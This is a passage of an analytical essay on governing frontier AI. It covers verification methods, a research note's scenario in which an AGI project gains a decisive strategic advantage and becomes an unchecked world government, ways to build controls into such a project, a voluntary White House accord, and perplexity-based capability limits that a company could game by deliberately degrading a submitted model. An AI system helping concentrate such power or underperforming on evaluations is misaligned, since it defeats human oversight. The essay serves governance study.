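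The experiment is encouraging because the fix was cheap, but the fix relied on a clear legal limit and instruments that could measure it, and both are missing for most dangers from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state.

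Auditors also learn secrets, which they might sell or lose. One remedy is an inspection that answers a single question and reveals nothing else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston showed how inspectors could check whether an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design.

Neutrons pass through the object and strike a bank of detectors. The owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead brings every total to the same number. If a real warhead would add 300 to one detector and the target is 1,000, that detector starts at 700. When the object is real, the inspectors see 1,000 on every detector and learn only that it matches a real warhead.

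The inspectors demand two identical banks to stop the owner from adjusting the starting counts to suit a fake. They choose at random which bank to use on a warhead they know is real and which to use on the disputed object. An owner who has prepared one bank to suit a fake has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection each time, and less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping ten times in a row.

The method cannot find an undeclared warhead hidden in a cellar. An authority that had to search for hidden weapons would still need to enter places against their owners' wishes. But where inspectors have a narrow enough question to answer, they need not be given much power.

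### An AI project that becomes a world government

All these devices assume that people design the central authority before it has power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from January, considers how one might arise by accident. It argues as follows:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the system follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
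2. If AGI rapidly improves itself, the project soon has systems far more capable than anyone else's.
3. Unless others act quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system.
4. The project then decides what happens to the world. It might give power back, but only if it chose to.

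The note treats this as a serious possibility, not a forecast. Slow progress or competitors that soon catch up would stop the sequence at the second step. A private company is the least likely to complete it, because its government has far more force and could take the company over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

To make such an outcome less bad, Forethought favours a project run by governments, because companies' rules were never meant for political power and might leave a chief executive in charge of the world. It wants several governments involved, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It also argues that countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the model or attack.

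The most controversial proposal is to limit membership to democracies. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while then including everyone else multiplies it by less than 100. It also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. This is a weak case for excluding people, because those left out would live under the same government, and counting the people represented does little to show whether the rest have any protection.

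The arrangement would be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, a satellite organisation that began under temporary agreements in 1964. Permanent agreements replaced these in 1973 and reduced the American share of the votes from a majority to at most 40 per cent. But the United States needed foreign partners to have a worldwide network, whereas a project with a decisive strategic advantage would not need partners.

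Members would have fixed votes, weighted partly by population. With one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The ancient Lycian league, which Montesquieu considered a model, gave three votes to its largest cities, two to medium-sized ones and one to the smallest.

The votes have to be fixed because AI might allow populations to grow very fast, especially if digital minds count as citizens. Suppose a member with 10 per cent of the people doubles its population every year while the others stay the same. With one vote per person, it would have a majority in four years. But if votes are fixed, after ten years 99 per cent of the people would have only 10 per cent of the votes. Forethought acknowledges this problem but does not solve it.

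The note says only that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive. Davidson and Hadshar considered whether a single project is a good idea in the first place, compared it with the alternatives, and tentatively concluded that it is not.

### Whether the checks would survive

A centre with a decisive strategic advantage can discard its checks. It can ignore a court, carry on after its mandate expires, or replace a keyholder who refuses. The Roman dictators' six-month limit failed in the same way once generals had armies that would follow them against the state. Forethought's multilateral project is especially exposed to this risk, because including more governments and the whole chip supply chain leaves fewer outsiders who could restrain it.

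The best reply is to build physical checks into the project before it has the advantage. Members could encrypt the model so that it runs only with keys from several countries. They could keep chip factories and data centres under separate control, and have independent teams train the model to refuse orders outside the charter. Anyone trying to escape these limits would have to begin while others could still stop them.

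How much this helps depends on timing. If a project has an eighth of the strength of everyone else combined and doubles its relative strength each month, it matches them in three months. A board that meets quarterly might get one chance to object. If all the safeguards fail and the advantage is complete, no constitutional device can help. The reply therefore supports preventing any project from gaining such a lead at least as much as it supports reforming the centre.

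Checks can also slow down defence, but time limits, audits and later review don't delay the first decision. Spare keyholders can even speed it up, because an urgent request can go to all five at once and needs only the first three who answer. Those three still need time to agree, so for a threat that allows only minutes they need a rule they have already accepted. Delay remains a strong objection to checks when a danger is both very fast and unforeseen.

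Finally, mandates grow because officials find new uses for old powers, and new dangers give them good reasons to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first inspected mainly the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared work. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

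That growth was sensible, and a mandate that could never change would have left the gap open. The best reply to the objection is to require fresh consent for each extension and to let each one lapse by default. Members could still agree to one reasonable extension after another until the authority had become something none of them would have accepted at the start. Requiring them to renew the whole mandate periodically would help, provided they could still bear the consequences of refusing.

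### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump compared the one-page document to a constitution and called it "morally binding", Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

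The accord is voluntary, so it creates hardly any central authority. It therefore poses little danger of tyranny by itself, but it also cannot stop a company that decides to take a risk. It calls for outside evaluators, but if the companies choose and pay them, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would be a modest change that greatly improved the accord. Amodei called the accord "a start", and it leaves room for later laws.

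The government has more power under its separate, unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review that keeps models in high-security environments, logs in detail who uses them, and limits access even for the company's employees. Those limits could stop executives from exploiting a model before anyone else has examined it. But the logs restrain officials only if someone outside the administration can read them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that government review of AI models itself needs public oversight.

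### Limits on capability

When the leaders of several AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, they did not specify how to measure it. One way would be to agree on limits to how capable an AI system may be. The limits could rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

Under such limits, as under Ackerman's scheme, development would stop at the limit unless somebody could show that going further was safe. The limits would also have a narrow purpose and leave several companies in existence. But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and companies that judge one another may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. The companies would also need a way to deal with one that refused to join.

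Everything depends on the yardstick. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing each one, its perplexity is

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower score. The score is easy to compute and reveals little about how a company built its model, so it could suit an inspection meant to protect company secrets.

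But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results, can make it much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards that kind of training. A company could also cheat by submitting a version that deliberately spreads probability over more words. If the same model gave each of the three words a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would double to 8, although it would be just as capable.

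These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they are not arguments against limits in general. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of dangerous abilities, such as the test networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. Independent examiners could run those tests on the full model. If the companies choose the tests themselves, each will prefer those on which its rivals reach the limit first.
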